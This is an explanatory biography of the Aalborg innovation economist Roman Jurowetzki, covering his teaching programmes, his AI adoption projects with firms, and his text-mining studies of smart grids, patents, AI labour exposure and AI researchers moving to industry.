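# Roman Jurowetzki: innovation economist and data scientist at Aalborg University

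## Career, teaching and AI projects

Roman Jurowetzki is an associate professor at Aalborg University Business School in Denmark, working in innovation studies and applied data science. He studies how technologies develop, mostly by using computers to analyze large sets of patents and scientific papers. He is known mainly for two studies, from 2021 and 2025, of AI researchers who leave universities for companies. Writers on AI policy cite this work in arguments over who controls the field. Universities and governments have less say over what AI research is about if a handful of firms employ the people with the scarcest skills, and Jurowetzki and his co-authors tried to measure how far that has gone.

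His discipline is innovation economics, the study of how new technologies arise, spread and change firms and economies. Innovation economists ask where a technology came from and why some firms adopt it years before others, whereas much of economics takes the available technology as given and asks how firms and households respond to it. The spread of ideas is hard to observe directly, so they rely on written records. These include bibliometric data, which are records of publications, authors, affiliations and citations used to measure research. Scientific papers normally name each author's employer, so a researcher's papers show roughly when she moved from a university to a company. Economists can also use natural language processing (NLP), a set of computer methods for analysing or producing human language, to compare the wording of far more patents than anyone could read and find inventions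 that resemble each other.

*Roman Jurowetzki*, a speaker biography in the Danish engineering weekly Ingeniøren, describes AI as both a subject Jurowetzki studies and a source of the methods he uses to study it.

### Doctorate and posts

Jurowetzki did his doctorate at Aalborg University, which dates his use of computational methods, especially NLP, to "his PhD work in 2012". A longer speaker biography from Ingeniøren gives this as "his PhD in 2012", which suggests he received the degree that year, but the university's wording indicates only that he was working on it then.

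He belongs to the business school's group of innovation economists, IKE (innovation, knowledge and economic dynamics), and to the Danish Research Unit for Industrial Dynamics (DRUID), a research network that dates from 1995. Aalborg University lists Bengt-Åke Lundvall, an economist who did much to establish the idea of a national system of innovation, among DRUID's participants. According to this idea, a country's technological record depends heavily on how its firms, universities and public bodies learn from one another. Someone trained in this tradition will probably see an AI scientist's change of employer as a shift in the whole system, while a labour economist might see it as a response to a wage offer.

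Jurowetzki also sits on the steering committee of CLAAUDIA, Aalborg's research computing unit, and helped found the university's computational social science project. He belongs to the speech and language group that Isabelle Augenstein and Christian Hardmeier lead at the Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre. His staff page there, *Roman Jurowetzki*, lists Copenhagen Business School and the University of Strasbourg as further affiliations. According to Ingeniøren, he contributes to open-source work in Denmark on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

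### Teaching

Jurowetzki co-founded two programmes that teach machine learning to students who did not come to university to learn programming. Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a person wrote.

The Social Data Science semester came first and is for students of social science, business and economics. Its teachers say on Aalborg University's programme page that they set it up because social scientists were using quantitative methods more and more, while universities offered few practical courses in them. Students begin with the core techniques of data science, then study networks and text, and then deep learning, which uses layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by the brain. They program in R and Python and learn to rent computing power from commercial providers. Aalborg University reports that Copenhagen Business School has also offered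 the semester since 2020.

*M2*, Aalborg University's 2022/23 description of the module on networks and text, includes sample questions from several fields. A marketing student might ask which customers influence the others, and a political scientist might ask how a certain group of voters sees a candidate. Another question, very close to Jurowetzki's own research, is whether patterns in companies' language can help explain how intensively they invest in research and development.

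The semester ends with a project worth 15 credits, a quarter of a full year's study. According to Aalborg University's *Social Data Science Semester Project* for 2025/26, students work alone or in groups of up to four on a real problem, if possible with data from a partner institution. They must collect and prepare the data, build a model, check its performance and defend the result in an oral exam.

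The second programme is a two-year master's degree in Business Data Science, taught in English. Its rules, Aalborg University's *Curriculum for the Master of Science (MSc) in Economics and Business Administration* (2022), took effect in September 2022. Applicants need 90 credits in business subjects, including 10 in statistics and quantitative methods, but none in programming. The first semester consists of data handling and applied machine learning (10 credits), NLP and network analysis (5) and a large project on data-driven business models (15). In the second semester students take deep learning, a course on data governance and ethics, and a longer one on data engineering, which includes keeping a machine-learning system running once a company depends on it. They also write another project. In the third semester they can take electives, work on a project with a company, study abroad or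 follow a track such as finance or marketing, and in the fourth they write their thesis.

The degree produces managers and analysts who can build a working model, and does not aim to train AI researchers. Aalborg University's 2026/27 module description for *Natural Language Processing and Network Analysis* still centres on business questions, such as whether an organisation can spot new themes in its internal communication.

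He has taught the same material to doctoral students. According to Aalborg University's timetable for a week-long course, he taught prediction and classification on the second day and spent nearly all of the fourth on text, starting with text as data, then exploring it and using it in machine-learning models. On the last day he shared sessions on collecting data from the web and explaining what a model has learned.

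In *Introduction to Natural Language Processing*, his slides for a doctoral course in November 2019, Jurowetzki (2019) introduces NLP to social scientists. He starts with picking out elements in texts, such as terms or hashtags, and following them over time. He says that searching for words from a fixed list is easy, but that entity extraction, in which the program has to recognise names of people, firms or places that nobody listed in advance, is harder. He then turns to methods that need no list, such as topic modelling. The program groups words that tend to appear in the same texts into themes and works out which themes each text contains, but the researcher still has to decide what the themes mean.

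Aalborg University's *(Voluntary) Assignments* for a 2021 course in Strasbourg supplied tweets for the exercises, some from members of the US Congress, labelled by party, and about 8,000 more on the 2020 presidential debate. For the graded assignment, students had to find their own topic and data. Jurowetzki has also taught machine learning and NLP to executives and at academic conferences, including DRUID's.

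### AI Denmark and the AI Growth Lab

Since 2021 Jurowetzki has led Aalborg's part of AI Denmark, a national project funded by the Danish Industry Foundation that helps small and medium-sized firms use AI. At the launch the foundation's chief executive, Thomas Hofman-Bang, cited a report by McKinsey, Innovation Fund Denmark and others, according to which only 5% of such firms used AI. Six institutions joined: Aalborg, the Technical University of Denmark, the University of Copenhagen, the IT University of Copenhagen, the Danish Technological Institute and the Alexandra Institute, a Danish IT research and advisory organisation. They planned to work with 120 firms over three years, 30 of them at Aalborg, according to Aalborg University.

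In the launch announcement, Jurowetzki said that traditional smaller firms lack the right mindset, people and strategy to see what AI could do for them, and that many assume only companies like Facebook, Google and Tesla use it. Once they understand the basic mechanics, he said, they will see that "it's primarily a business challenge and not a technical challenge".

He leads Aalborg University Business School's AI Growth Lab, which houses AI Denmark at Aalborg and works from the same premise. According to the lab's web page, many AI projects have disappointing results because they focus too much on the technology and too little on the business case. The lab advises organisations that are starting to work with data, studies how companies build machine learning into their processes, and gives students practical cases. Louise Kringelum directs its research on organisation and strategy.

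In AI Denmark's first phase, which ran from January 2021 to March 2024, firms signed up for six months. Each got its own pilot project, along with workshops on particular AI techniques and the organisational changes they require. In *AI Denmark*, Søltoft writes as an adviser who guided one of the companies. The second phase began in January 2024 and runs until the end of 2026. Aalborg University describes it as a national platform for research-based work with smaller firms.

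In early 2026 the Alexandra Institute advertised a free five-week course for companies in Jutland, the Danish mainland, with room for two people from each. It began with an hour online in February, followed by a full day in Aarhus on 4 March and then individual feedback. Specialists from the institute and from Aalborg's business school helped participants choose a business problem, judge whether their data and organisation were ready, and sketch a route to a possible AI solution. Firms did not have to buy or install anything. The teacher from Aalborg was Eskil Olav Andersen, a postdoctoral researcher on Jurowetzki's team.

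The best-documented result comes from a course run by DTU, not Aalborg. OxyGuard International, which makes monitoring equipment for fish farms, joined AI Denmark in 2023. It later developed a system that records fish feeding with underwater microphones, turns the sound into images and uses image-recognition software to estimate when the fish have had enough, so the farmer can stop feeding. DTU Compute (2025), the department that taught the course, reports that this reduces feed use by about 20%. The department did not build the technology, but it calls the training crucial to the work that followed.

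This is a good outcome for OxyGuard but weak evidence about the programme. The firm's story came out because it had won a prize of DKK 200,000 from the Danish Industry Foundation, which also funds AI Denmark, and we can infer little from a prizewinner about how the typical participant fared. The case also fits only half of Jurowetzki's diagnosis. As he would predict, OxyGuard did need to see a use for AI in its own business. But turning the noise of feeding fish into a signal to stop feeding them is a real technical problem, and the company has since taken on an industrial PhD student together with DTU.

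### Green transition policy and the national AI centre

Jurowetzki moves from firms to public policy in two newer projects. One is the Green Transition Policy Centre (GreenTraC), which runs from September 2024 to August 2029 with funding from the Carlsberg Foundation. Teis Hansen of the University of Copenhagen leads the centre, according to DTU, which is a partner along with Copenhagen and Aalborg. Jurowetzki, Ina Drejer and Christian Østergaard are the principal investigators for Aalborg's share.

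The centre studies policy mixes, the combinations of taxes, subsidies, rules and other measures that a government applies to a sector. It compares the mixes that Denmark, Norway and Sweden use to cut emissions from food and farming, shipping, and heavy industries such as cement and chemicals. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Green Transition Policy Centre (GreenTraC)*, the researchers will analyse a database of scientific, technological, industrial and policy documents with NLP and network methods to see how relations between the main actors change. They will also carry out detailed case studies. Aalborg University also lists generative AI among the methods and promises to share the data and workflows openly. Jurowetzki uses a similar approach to study technologies.

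The other project is the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA), which the Danish government launched to study how a democracy should develop and govern AI. The University of Copenhagen (2025) announced the centre on 1 April in *New national centre to strengthen responsible use of artificial intelligence*, and it opened on 9 May. Copenhagen leads it in collaboration with Aalborg. Witten and Hennings (2025) report in *AAU part of new AI-center* that Jurowetzki is one of ten lead researchers. The director is Rebecca Adler-Nissen, a political scientist at Copenhagen, and her deputy is Thomas Moeslund of Aalborg, who also works on AI Denmark.

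CAISA has about DKK 50 million for its first three years. Four pilot projects were under way when it opened, according to University Post's *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen*. One examines how people use generative AI in daily life and what Danes think of AI in public institutions. The centre also plans short briefs for officials and companies with no time for academic articles.

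Jurowetzki also discussed AI in government in a talk. In the undated abstract, ITAPA's *Roman Jurowetzki*, he promised a critical look at language models in Danish public services and at how national authorities could adopt them responsibly and in a unified way. Danish journalists have covered him on related subjects. Aalborg University lists press items under his name on AI in customer service (August 2023), a possible state chatbot (October 2023) and Microsoft's partnership with a European AI company (February and March 2024), among other subjects.

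### Collaborators

Jurowetzki wrote the 2021 study of AI researchers with Daniel Hain and with Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, who were then at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. He and Hain wrote the 2025 follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, with Kevin Wirtz and Stefano Bianchini, an economist at the University of Strasbourg. In 2023 he produced a 179-page report for UNESCO with Mariagrazia Squicciarini, Hain and Lihui Xu on neurotechnology, the devices and methods that record or influence nervous system activity. He presented it that July at a conference on the ethics of neurotechnology.

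Hain has been involved in all of this work. He is an associate professor of innovation economics and data science at Aalborg and, according to the university, a member of the IKE group. He teaches on the Social Data Science semester and the doctoral course, directs the AI Growth Lab's research on machine learning, and worked on the first phase of AI Denmark. In September 2018 he and Jurowetzki, with Tobias Buchmann, Patrick Wolf and Paul Simmering, won the "Big Data Analytics" challenge of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic and patent statistics. Hain and Jurowetzki also built PatentSBERTa, a tool for comparing patents by their text, with Hamid Bekamiri. The PatentSBERTa paper had 35 Scopus citations on Jurowetzki's Aalborg University profile in 2026, compared with three for the 2025 study of AI researchers.

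## Measuring technological change from text

Economists often measure technological change by counting patents or tracing which ones cite each other. In *Unpacking Big Systems*, Jurowetzki (2015) argued that these methods leave out much of what shapes a technology, because patents record what people have invented but rarely whether anyone uses it. Regulations, existing infrastructure and customers' habits hardly appear in them. Earlier researchers, for example, had taken new US patents in a field as a sign that the technology was developing in the United States, which follows only if patents lead fairly directly to use.

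Ready-made categories are also a problem, because a researcher who starts from them will probably miss whatever they leave out. Jurowetzki studied the smart grid, an electricity network that uses measurement and communication technology to balance supply and demand automatically. Such balancing matters more as wind and sun replace power plants that operators can turn up and down. The International Energy Agency lists eight types of smart-grid technology, including advanced meters and charging equipment for electric cars. The list has no entry for district heating, in which pipes carry hot water from central plants, although Denmark has long heated many of its buildings this way.

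### Denmark's smart grid

Jurowetzki therefore derived the categories from the texts. He used two sets of Danish texts. For the first, he collected 102 descriptions of smart-grid projects, usually about 500 words long, from a public database of energy research and kept 99. For the second, he collected 813 articles published in trade and industry periodicals between 2004 and 2013. He dropped articles that were very short, were not in Danish or never mentioned Denmark. He also dropped those that mentioned a project or research in the title or introduction, because he wanted a view of the field separate from the project descriptions, which left 574 articles.

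The program then reduced each text to a list of terms. It labelled every word by its part of speech, kept nouns and common phrases such as "flexible consumption", and threw out stock words and any term that occurred only once in the collection. It also cut words back to their stems, so that singular and plural forms counted as the same term. Each remaining term got a weight, called TF-IDF:

weight = (occurrences in the text ÷ length of the text) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the term)

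A term that occurs in every text has a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. A term that appears often in one text and in few others gets a high weight.

Each text was now a long list of weights. Jurowetzki shortened the lists with latent semantic analysis, which merges terms that tend to appear together, and set the new length at 400. That is more than the number of project descriptions, so for those 99 texts on their own the method had little to compress. To compare two texts, he took the cosine of the angle between their lists, A and B:

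cos(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The bottom line treats the two lists as arrows in space and multiplies their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Finally, he linked similar texts in networks, keeping the strongest fifth of the links among the project descriptions and roughly the strongest tenth among the articles. He used the Louvain method, a standard algorithm, to split each network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. He could identify each group's topic from its highest-weighted terms.

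The projects fell into 12 groups. The largest was district heating, with 16 projects, which were also the oldest on average. Other groups covered flexible consumption (14 projects), heat pumps (12) and electric vehicles. Heat pumps use electricity to move heat into buildings, and Danes have bought them since the oil crisis of the 1970s. District heating and heat pumps also formed groups in the trade articles, where the largest group, with 112 articles, was about business and exports. Writers were interested in heat pumps because heat can be stored, so the pumps can run when there is plenty of wind power. Jurowetzki concluded that new combinations of old and new technologies were the main driver of change in the Danish grid, a pattern that someone working from the agency's list could easily have missed.

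The groups were rather loose, which he attributed to projects that span several technologies. Company names also distorted the grouping. Two of the article groups formed around the energy organisations Dong Energy and Dansk Energi, and he suggested that later versions remove names automatically. He manually excluded five overview articles that linked to almost everything. He interpreted some groups by reading their texts, but did not test the groups against an expert classification.

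The choice of texts is probably the bigger problem. One newsletter, Nyhedsbladet Dansk Energi, supplied 253 of the 574 articles (44%), so the results largely reflect its coverage rather than the views of Danish industry as a whole.

### Established firms in the new grid

In his doctoral thesis, *Exploring Transition of Large Technological Systems through Relational Data* (2016), Jurowetzki suggested that researchers and policymakers should think of a Danish "smart energy system", not just a smart electricity grid. He also found that established energy firms were coming to dominate the transformation. These firms bring resources, skills and connections, but they own much of the existing system and may want to preserve it.

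Hain and Jurowetzki (2017) examined this second point in *Incremental by Design?*, using records of who worked with whom. They studied 75 publicly funded smart-grid projects from 2009 to 2012, which involved 132 organisations. With help from three managers of energy associations, they classified 27 of these as incumbents, meaning firms with a strong stake in the traditional energy sector. They drew a link from each project's leader to each of its partners, since the leader usually writes the application and decides most of the content.

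They then fitted a stochastic actor-oriented model, which treats yearly changes in a network as a series of small decisions by its members and estimates which characteristics make an organisation more likely to add a link. As project leaders, incumbents were more likely to add partners, even after the model allowed for their size, age and existing links (a coefficient of 2.76, with a standard error of 0.48). Organisations that already led many partners tended to gain still more, and this tendency was stronger for incumbents.

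The data include only funded projects. As the authors acknowledge, the incumbents may have sought leadership more eagerly, or the funders may have preferred them. The chapter also measures who leads the research, not what it produces. It makes a good case that incumbents were moving to the centre. The idea that they make the resulting technology less radical comes from earlier literature, and the network model does not test it.

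### PatentSBERTa

Counting words can make two texts look unrelated when they describe the same device in different words. Latent semantic analysis helps only partly, and patents are full of technical and legal jargon. *PatentSBERTa* (Bekamiri, Hain and Jurowetzki, 2021) used a neural language model instead. The journal version was published in September 2024, according to Aalborg University, but the figures below are from the 2021 draft.

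The model uses only a patent's first claim, which it turns into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent protects, and later ones often build on the first.

The starting point was SBERT, a version of the language model BERT designed for comparing sentences. BERT has to process every pair of texts together, and finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes it about 65 hours. SBERT processes each text once and compares the stored lists, which takes about five seconds. To do this well in a specialised field, however, it needs example pairs with similarity scores, and the authors had none for patent claims. They made their own in three steps:

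1. They trained a slower model, RoBERTa, on a public set of general sentence pairs with similarity scores.
2. They used RoBERTa to score 3,432 pairs of patent claims.
3. They trained SBERT on those scores together with the general pairs.

The finished model compares patents with the same cosine formula as the smart-grid study. Suppose we want to classify an invented patent A, for a bicycle brake, and its embedding has only two numbers, (4, 3). Real embeddings have hundreds. There are two other invented patents: B, for a scooter brake, at (3, 4), and C, for an ice-cream machine, at (−3, 4). All three lists have length 5, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. Then:

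cos(A, B) = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96

cos(A, C) = (4 × −3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0 ÷ 25 = 0

One way to classify a patent is to give it the class of its nearest neighbour, the patent with the most similar text. PatentSBERTa uses the eight nearest patents and can assign several classes at once.

The dataset contained 1,492,294 US patents from 2013 to 2017, of which 8% (119,384) were held back for testing. The model chose among 663 subclasses of the Cooperative Patent Classification, a standard system for sorting patents by technology. Of the subclasses it predicted, 74% were correct (its precision), and it found 60% of those it should have (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 66.48%. The draft gives the accuracy as 54% in the abstract and 58% in the results.

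Bekamiri and colleagues concluded that their model outperformed the best earlier ones. They compared it mainly with DeepPatent, an older neural network, and PatentBERT, a version of BERT trained to classify patents.

| Model | Text used | Classes predicted per patent | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPatent | Title and abstract | Five | Below 43% |
| PatentBERT | Title and abstract | Five | 45% |
| PatentBERT | Claims | One | 67% |
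| PatentSBERTa | First claim | Varies | 66.48% |

The claim holds only against PatentBERT's five-class scores. A model that must predict five classes for a patent that has two will get at least three wrong. When only its top prediction counted, PatentBERT scored slightly higher than PatentSBERTa. The tests also used different sets of patents, so the two models probably classify about equally well.

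PatentSBERTa is more useful in other ways. In one example, it searched the whole collection for the patents closest to one processor design in about half a second. Users can also check a predicted class by reading the neighbouring patents it was based on. The scores are now dated because SBERT and RoBERTa are from 2019, and language models have improved greatly since then.

For an economist, the similarity scores matter more than the predicted classes, which serve mainly to check them. If close neighbours usually share a class, the scores must capture something about technology. But this check is too coarse to show whether a score of 0.92 means nearly the same invention or just the same field. That would require pairs of patents scored by experts, and the authors named building such a set as future work. For now, the model's measure of similarity comes largely from RoBERTa, which learned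 it from general sentences rather than from engineers' judgments.

### AI in public debate and at work

Two papers from 2025 apply text analysis to AI. One is *The Hopes and Fears of Artificial Intelligence*, which Jurowetzki and Hain wrote with Elmholdt, Agger Nielsen and Florczak. It is a comparative computational discourse analysis, in which researchers use software to compare how large collections of texts treat the same subject.

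Such comparisons depend heavily on whose texts are included. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype* that coverage in three leading US newspapers was mostly cautious about AI, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. A collection with many company statements would therefore probably contain more hope than one of ordinary reporting.

In *Mapping AI's Labor Impact* (2025), Jurowetzki, Squicciarini and Abbonato estimated how exposed different occupations are to AI. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes 18,796 tasks in 932 occupations, and asked Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to rate how well AI could do each task. A rating of 1 means that a human has to be there, 4 that AI performs well with some oversight, and 5 that it needs no human. Counselling a pet owner about euthanasia got a 1, and analysing the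 probable outcome of a legal case got a 4.

The calculation has four steps:

- Adjusted suitability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rating − 2.5))
- Technical possibility = adjusted suitability × the average of the task's frequency, importance and relevance, each on a scale from 0 to 1
- Adoption factor = (adoption rating + 5 − barrier rating) ÷ 10
- Exposure = (technical possibility + adoption factor) ÷ 2

The adoption rating draws on 3,272 AI products extracted from technology news. Each occupation was matched with the ten most relevant products, and Llama then rated from 1 to 5 how readily the occupation could adopt AI. It separately rated barriers such as resistance from staff.

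The first formula converts a hypothetical task's suitability rating of 4 to 0.82. If the task's frequency, importance and relevance average 0.5, its technical possibility is 0.41. If its adoption and barrier ratings are both 3, its adoption factor is 0.5 and its exposure is about 0.45.

Clerical workers were the most exposed group in Europe, with 61.1% of their tasks scoring a 4, compared with 19.9% for service and sales workers. The authors estimate that about 42 million European and 34 million US workers are in highly exposed occupations. They say the European figure covers clerical workers, technicians and managers, but in their data the first two groups alone total 42 million, and adding managers would bring the total to about 50 million.

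As a check, a second model, DeepSeek R1, rated 5,000 of the tasks. It gave the same rating as Llama 71.1% of the time and differed by more than one point in only 4.6% of cases. This agreement supports the general pattern more than the headline percentages, which depend on how many tasks get a 4. Llama gave a 4 to about 34% of the tasks in this sample, while DeepSeek gave a 4 or 5 to only about 24%. The two models were also trained on much the same kind of text, so they could make the same mistakes.

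Jurowetzki and colleagues also report that AI adoption seems to exceed what is technically possible, especially among managers. The paper's adoption figures are estimates by Llama, not counts of firms using AI. The score for technical possibility falls when a task is infrequent or less important, but the adoption score does not, so adoption will often score higher for that reason alone. Jurowetzki and colleagues warn that the gap may reflect limits of their model. All the ratings date from December 2024 and describe much weaker AI than today's.

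Even a perfect exposure score would not predict job losses. Most occupations mix tasks that AI can do with tasks it can't, and a score of 4 still implies some human oversight. If AI takes over part of a job, the employer may cut staff, but may also reassign them or sell more because the service has become cheaper.

Past job forecasts are a reason for caution. One prominent estimate was that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad, but ten years later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth (Anthropic, 2026). In its own March 2026 study, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, found limited evidence that AI had affected employment so far.

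However, exposure does seem to matter for particular tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found, using US data from 2010 to 2023, that demand for labour fell in tasks with higher exposure. Their model separates this direct substitution from the indirect effects of shifting work elsewhere. The first signs may also appear in hiring before unemployment. According to Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*, researchers have found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but companies may be hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations.

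## The 2021 study of AI researchers moving to industry

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), examines which AI researchers leave universities for companies and how much influence they have afterwards. They worry that the public loses influence over the field as research and researchers move into companies, a shift they call the privatisation of AI research. The preprint came out in February 2021 and its data end in 2020, so it describes the job market before ChatGPT.

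### Why companies do basic research

Companies do basic research, though we might expect them to leave it to universities. Such research aims at understanding rather than a particular product, and once a company publishes the results, its competitors can use them for free.

But firms can benefit in other ways. A company with its own scientists can more easily understand and use outside discoveries. Many good scientists want to publish, so a firm that lets them can hire better people. Being first with a method can also be valuable, even if rivals copy it a year later. AI research can reach products very quickly. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. By 2020 a model based on it was helping to run Google's search engine, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

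Companies have most reason to study what suits their own business, as Juan Mateos-Garcia, who co-wrote the preprint, argued with Joel Klinger in a later essay for the OECD. They point out that large technology companies own huge datasets and a great deal of computing power, so these companies invest in deep learning methods that use both, and in applications such as search and targeted advertising. A hospital may need a system whose decisions doctors can inspect, and a school may have too little data for deep learning to work well. If most of the best researchers work for companies with plenty of data, fewer will work on these problems. University research can also shift toward companies' interests if universities depend on them for money, data or computers.

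### The Gebru case

Jurowetzki and colleagues open their paper with a dispute from two months earlier. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on 2 December 2020 that the company had forced her out. She had written a paper on the risks of large language models with several Google colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender, and Google had asked her to withdraw it.

The draft discussed the energy such models consume, the racist and sexist text in their training data, and how easily people could use them to deceive others. It also warned of "misdirected research effort", which is very close to the concern in the preprint. Companies kept investing in models that manipulate language well because they could make money from them, so less work went into systems that might really understand language or learn from smaller, carefully chosen datasets.

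Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research and that Google had accepted Gebru's offer to resign. Gebru says Google fired her after she accused it, in an email to colleagues, of paying only lip service to diversity (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*).

Still, the case clearly shows what the authors feared. Google was selling products built on a technology while deciding whether its own staff could publish criticism of it. A university would rarely have such a direct commercial reason to object. The study can't measure how often this happens, because a paper that a company suppresses leaves no publication record. Gebru's paper did come out, at a conference in 2021.

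### Finding the moves

Jurowetzki and his co-authors used 786,118 papers from 2000 to 2020 from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, citations, authors, institutions and fields of study. According to the project's code repository, Nesta's *The Privatization of AI Research*, they selected papers that the database had tagged as machine learning, deep learning or reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error). They also kept papers without a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign. This was sensible because AI researchers often post their work online before they publish it formally, if they ever do.

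The tags make the sample narrower than "AI researchers" suggests. It would probably leave out someone who worked only on logic-based reasoning, but could include a biologist who often used machine learning.

Jurowetzki and his co-authors counted an industry transition when the affiliation on a researcher's papers changed from mainly academic to mainly corporate. For example, a researcher who listed a university on every paper until 2014 and Google on nearly all of them from 2016 would count. Someone who spent a summer at Google and published a single paper from there would not, because their main affiliation would still be academic.

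This method will often date moves late, because papers appear months after the work behind them. More seriously, it misses researchers who join a company and stop publishing, since they never appear with a corporate affiliation. This is common enough to matter. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which used US employment records, found that researchers who leave academia for good publish 65% fewer papers a year on average. The 2021 study therefore probably undercounts moves, and it is most likely to miss the people its argument is about, those whose work has become entirely private.

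Of the 60,701 researchers in the study, 89% stayed in academia, 3% were in industry and 8%, or about 5,000 people, moved. The net flow from academia to industry grew over the period. It was especially strong from elite institutions to technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

In the study, a quarter of the recorded moves from the top five institutions went to industry. Two later papers misreported this as a share of researchers rather than of moves. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) gave the figure as 25% of AI researchers moving to industry from those institutions, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reported that 25% of the researchers at the top five institutions move to industry.

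Both versions are wrong, because the figure is a share of moves and most researchers don't move. For example, if a university had 1,000 AI researchers and 100 changed employer, 25 of them to join companies, a quarter of the moves would be to industry, but only 2.5% of the researchers would have gone there.

Nobody can extend the study with new data from the same source. Microsoft announced that it would retire its academic website and data service at the end of 2021, and Jurowetzki and his co-authors switched to the OpenAlex database for the 2025 follow-up.

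### Who moved

A simple comparison of researchers who had moved to industry by 2020 with those who hadn't would mislead in two ways. It would count someone who finished a doctorate in 2019 as a permanent stayer, although she may well leave in 2022, and it would treat a move after two years the same as a move after fifteen.

A survival model deals with both problems. Medical researchers use such models to study how long patients live after a treatment, which explains the name. Here the event is an industry transition. Each researcher contributes information for as long as the data follow her, and if she hasn't moved by the end, the model uses only the fact that she hadn't moved yet. The model estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which people who have not yet moved do so at a given time:

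hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are a researcher's characteristics, such as whether she works on deep learning. The b's are coefficients estimated from the data. The baseline is the hazard for someone whose x's are all zero. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives a hazard ratio, the number by which the hazard is multiplied when that characteristic goes up by one. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people move at twice the rate.

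For deep learning, the coefficient was 0.568 in the simpler version of the model and 0.177 with all the controls:

e^0.568 ≈ 1.76

e^0.177 ≈ 1.19

So deep learning researchers moved at a 76% higher rate at first sight, but at only a 19% higher rate than colleagues who were similar in the other respects the authors measured. If 2% of the other researchers moved in a given year, we would expect about 3.5% of the deep learning researchers to move according to the first estimate and 2.4% according to the second. (The 2% is invented.)

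The study controls for citations, number of papers, gender and existing ties to industry. More highly cited researchers were more likely to move, which fits the idea that companies try to recruit the most influential researchers. The number of papers must be included separately because a researcher can publish a lot without having a high average impact, and a company may care about only one of the two. Leaving out gender or industry ties could also distort the results. If deep learning researchers already had more contacts in companies, for example, omitting those contacts would make deep learning appear to cause moves that the contacts caused.

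The 1.19 figure isn't necessarily the better estimate, though. A company may approach a researcher because she knows deep learning, work with her for a few years and then hire her. In that case, the industry ties are part of how deep learning leads to a job, so controlling for them leaves out some of its effect. The full effect could lie between the two figures.

More senior researchers were less likely to move. The estimated coefficient is far too large to be plausible, so only its direction is useful. That direction is unsurprising, because a professor with a permanent post and a research group has more to give up than someone on a two-year contract.

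### Citations after a move

The authors then asked how moving to industry affects a researcher's influence, measured by citations. Movers were more highly cited than other researchers before they left, so the authors matched them with stayers, academics who had similar records but did not go to a company.

Researchers who stayed in academia have no moving date, so they have no "before" and "after" to compare. Jurowetzki and his co-authors gave them an artificial transition date, as if they had moved too. Suppose Anna joins a company in 2012 and Ben, whose record is much like hers, stays at his university. If Ben's artificial date is also 2012, we can compare how each of them changed around that year.

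This comparison is a difference-in-differences:

effect = (movers after − movers before) − (stayers after − stayers before)

The outcome was each researcher's citation rank relative to others. Ranks are easier to compare over time than raw counts because the number of AI papers, and therefore citations, has grown enormously. Suppose Anna moves to industry and her rank rises from 0.60 to 0.72, while Ben doesn't move and his rises from 0.60 to 0.64. The estimated effect of Anna's move is her gain minus Ben's, or 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08.

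I made up Anna and Ben's ranks to match the real result.

 The study's estimate was an initial gain of 0.080, which then shrank by 0.007 for each year the researcher spent in industry. After five years 0.045 is left, and the advantage disappears when

0.080 − 0.007 × years = 0

years = 0.080 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 11.4

The authors put it at about ten years.

### Is this privatisation?

Jurowetzki and colleagues conclude that the pattern points to more privatisation of AI knowledge than if these high-impact researchers had stayed in academia. Companies recruit people whose work is unusually influential, but the longer those people stay, the smaller their advantage over similar academics becomes. Jurowetzki and colleagues put most weight on this decline, which we would expect if the researchers' best work gradually became private.

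The initial gain doesn't fit this story well. By the study's estimates, other scientists cite the movers more for about a decade after the move than they would have had the movers stayed at their universities. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, took the same gain as a sign that companies have inherent advantages in doing influential research. Better computers and larger datasets could easily produce this gain.

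If the decline continues in a straight line, the movers fall behind after 11 years, but their earlier advantage is so large that the total only evens out after about 23 years, longer than the 21 years the data cover. Only people who moved by 2009 could be observed for 11 years afterwards, and they left before the deep learning boom, often for a rather different kind of job. The estimate of when the advantage disappears therefore depends heavily on early movers and on the assumption of a straight line.

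It's also hard to treat both the initial gain in citations and the later decline as evidence of privatisation without changing what citations are taken to measure. The gain over the first decade looks like a benefit if citations measure a contribution to public knowledge. It is worrying if they measure a company's power to set the field's agenda, but then the later decline should be reassuring.

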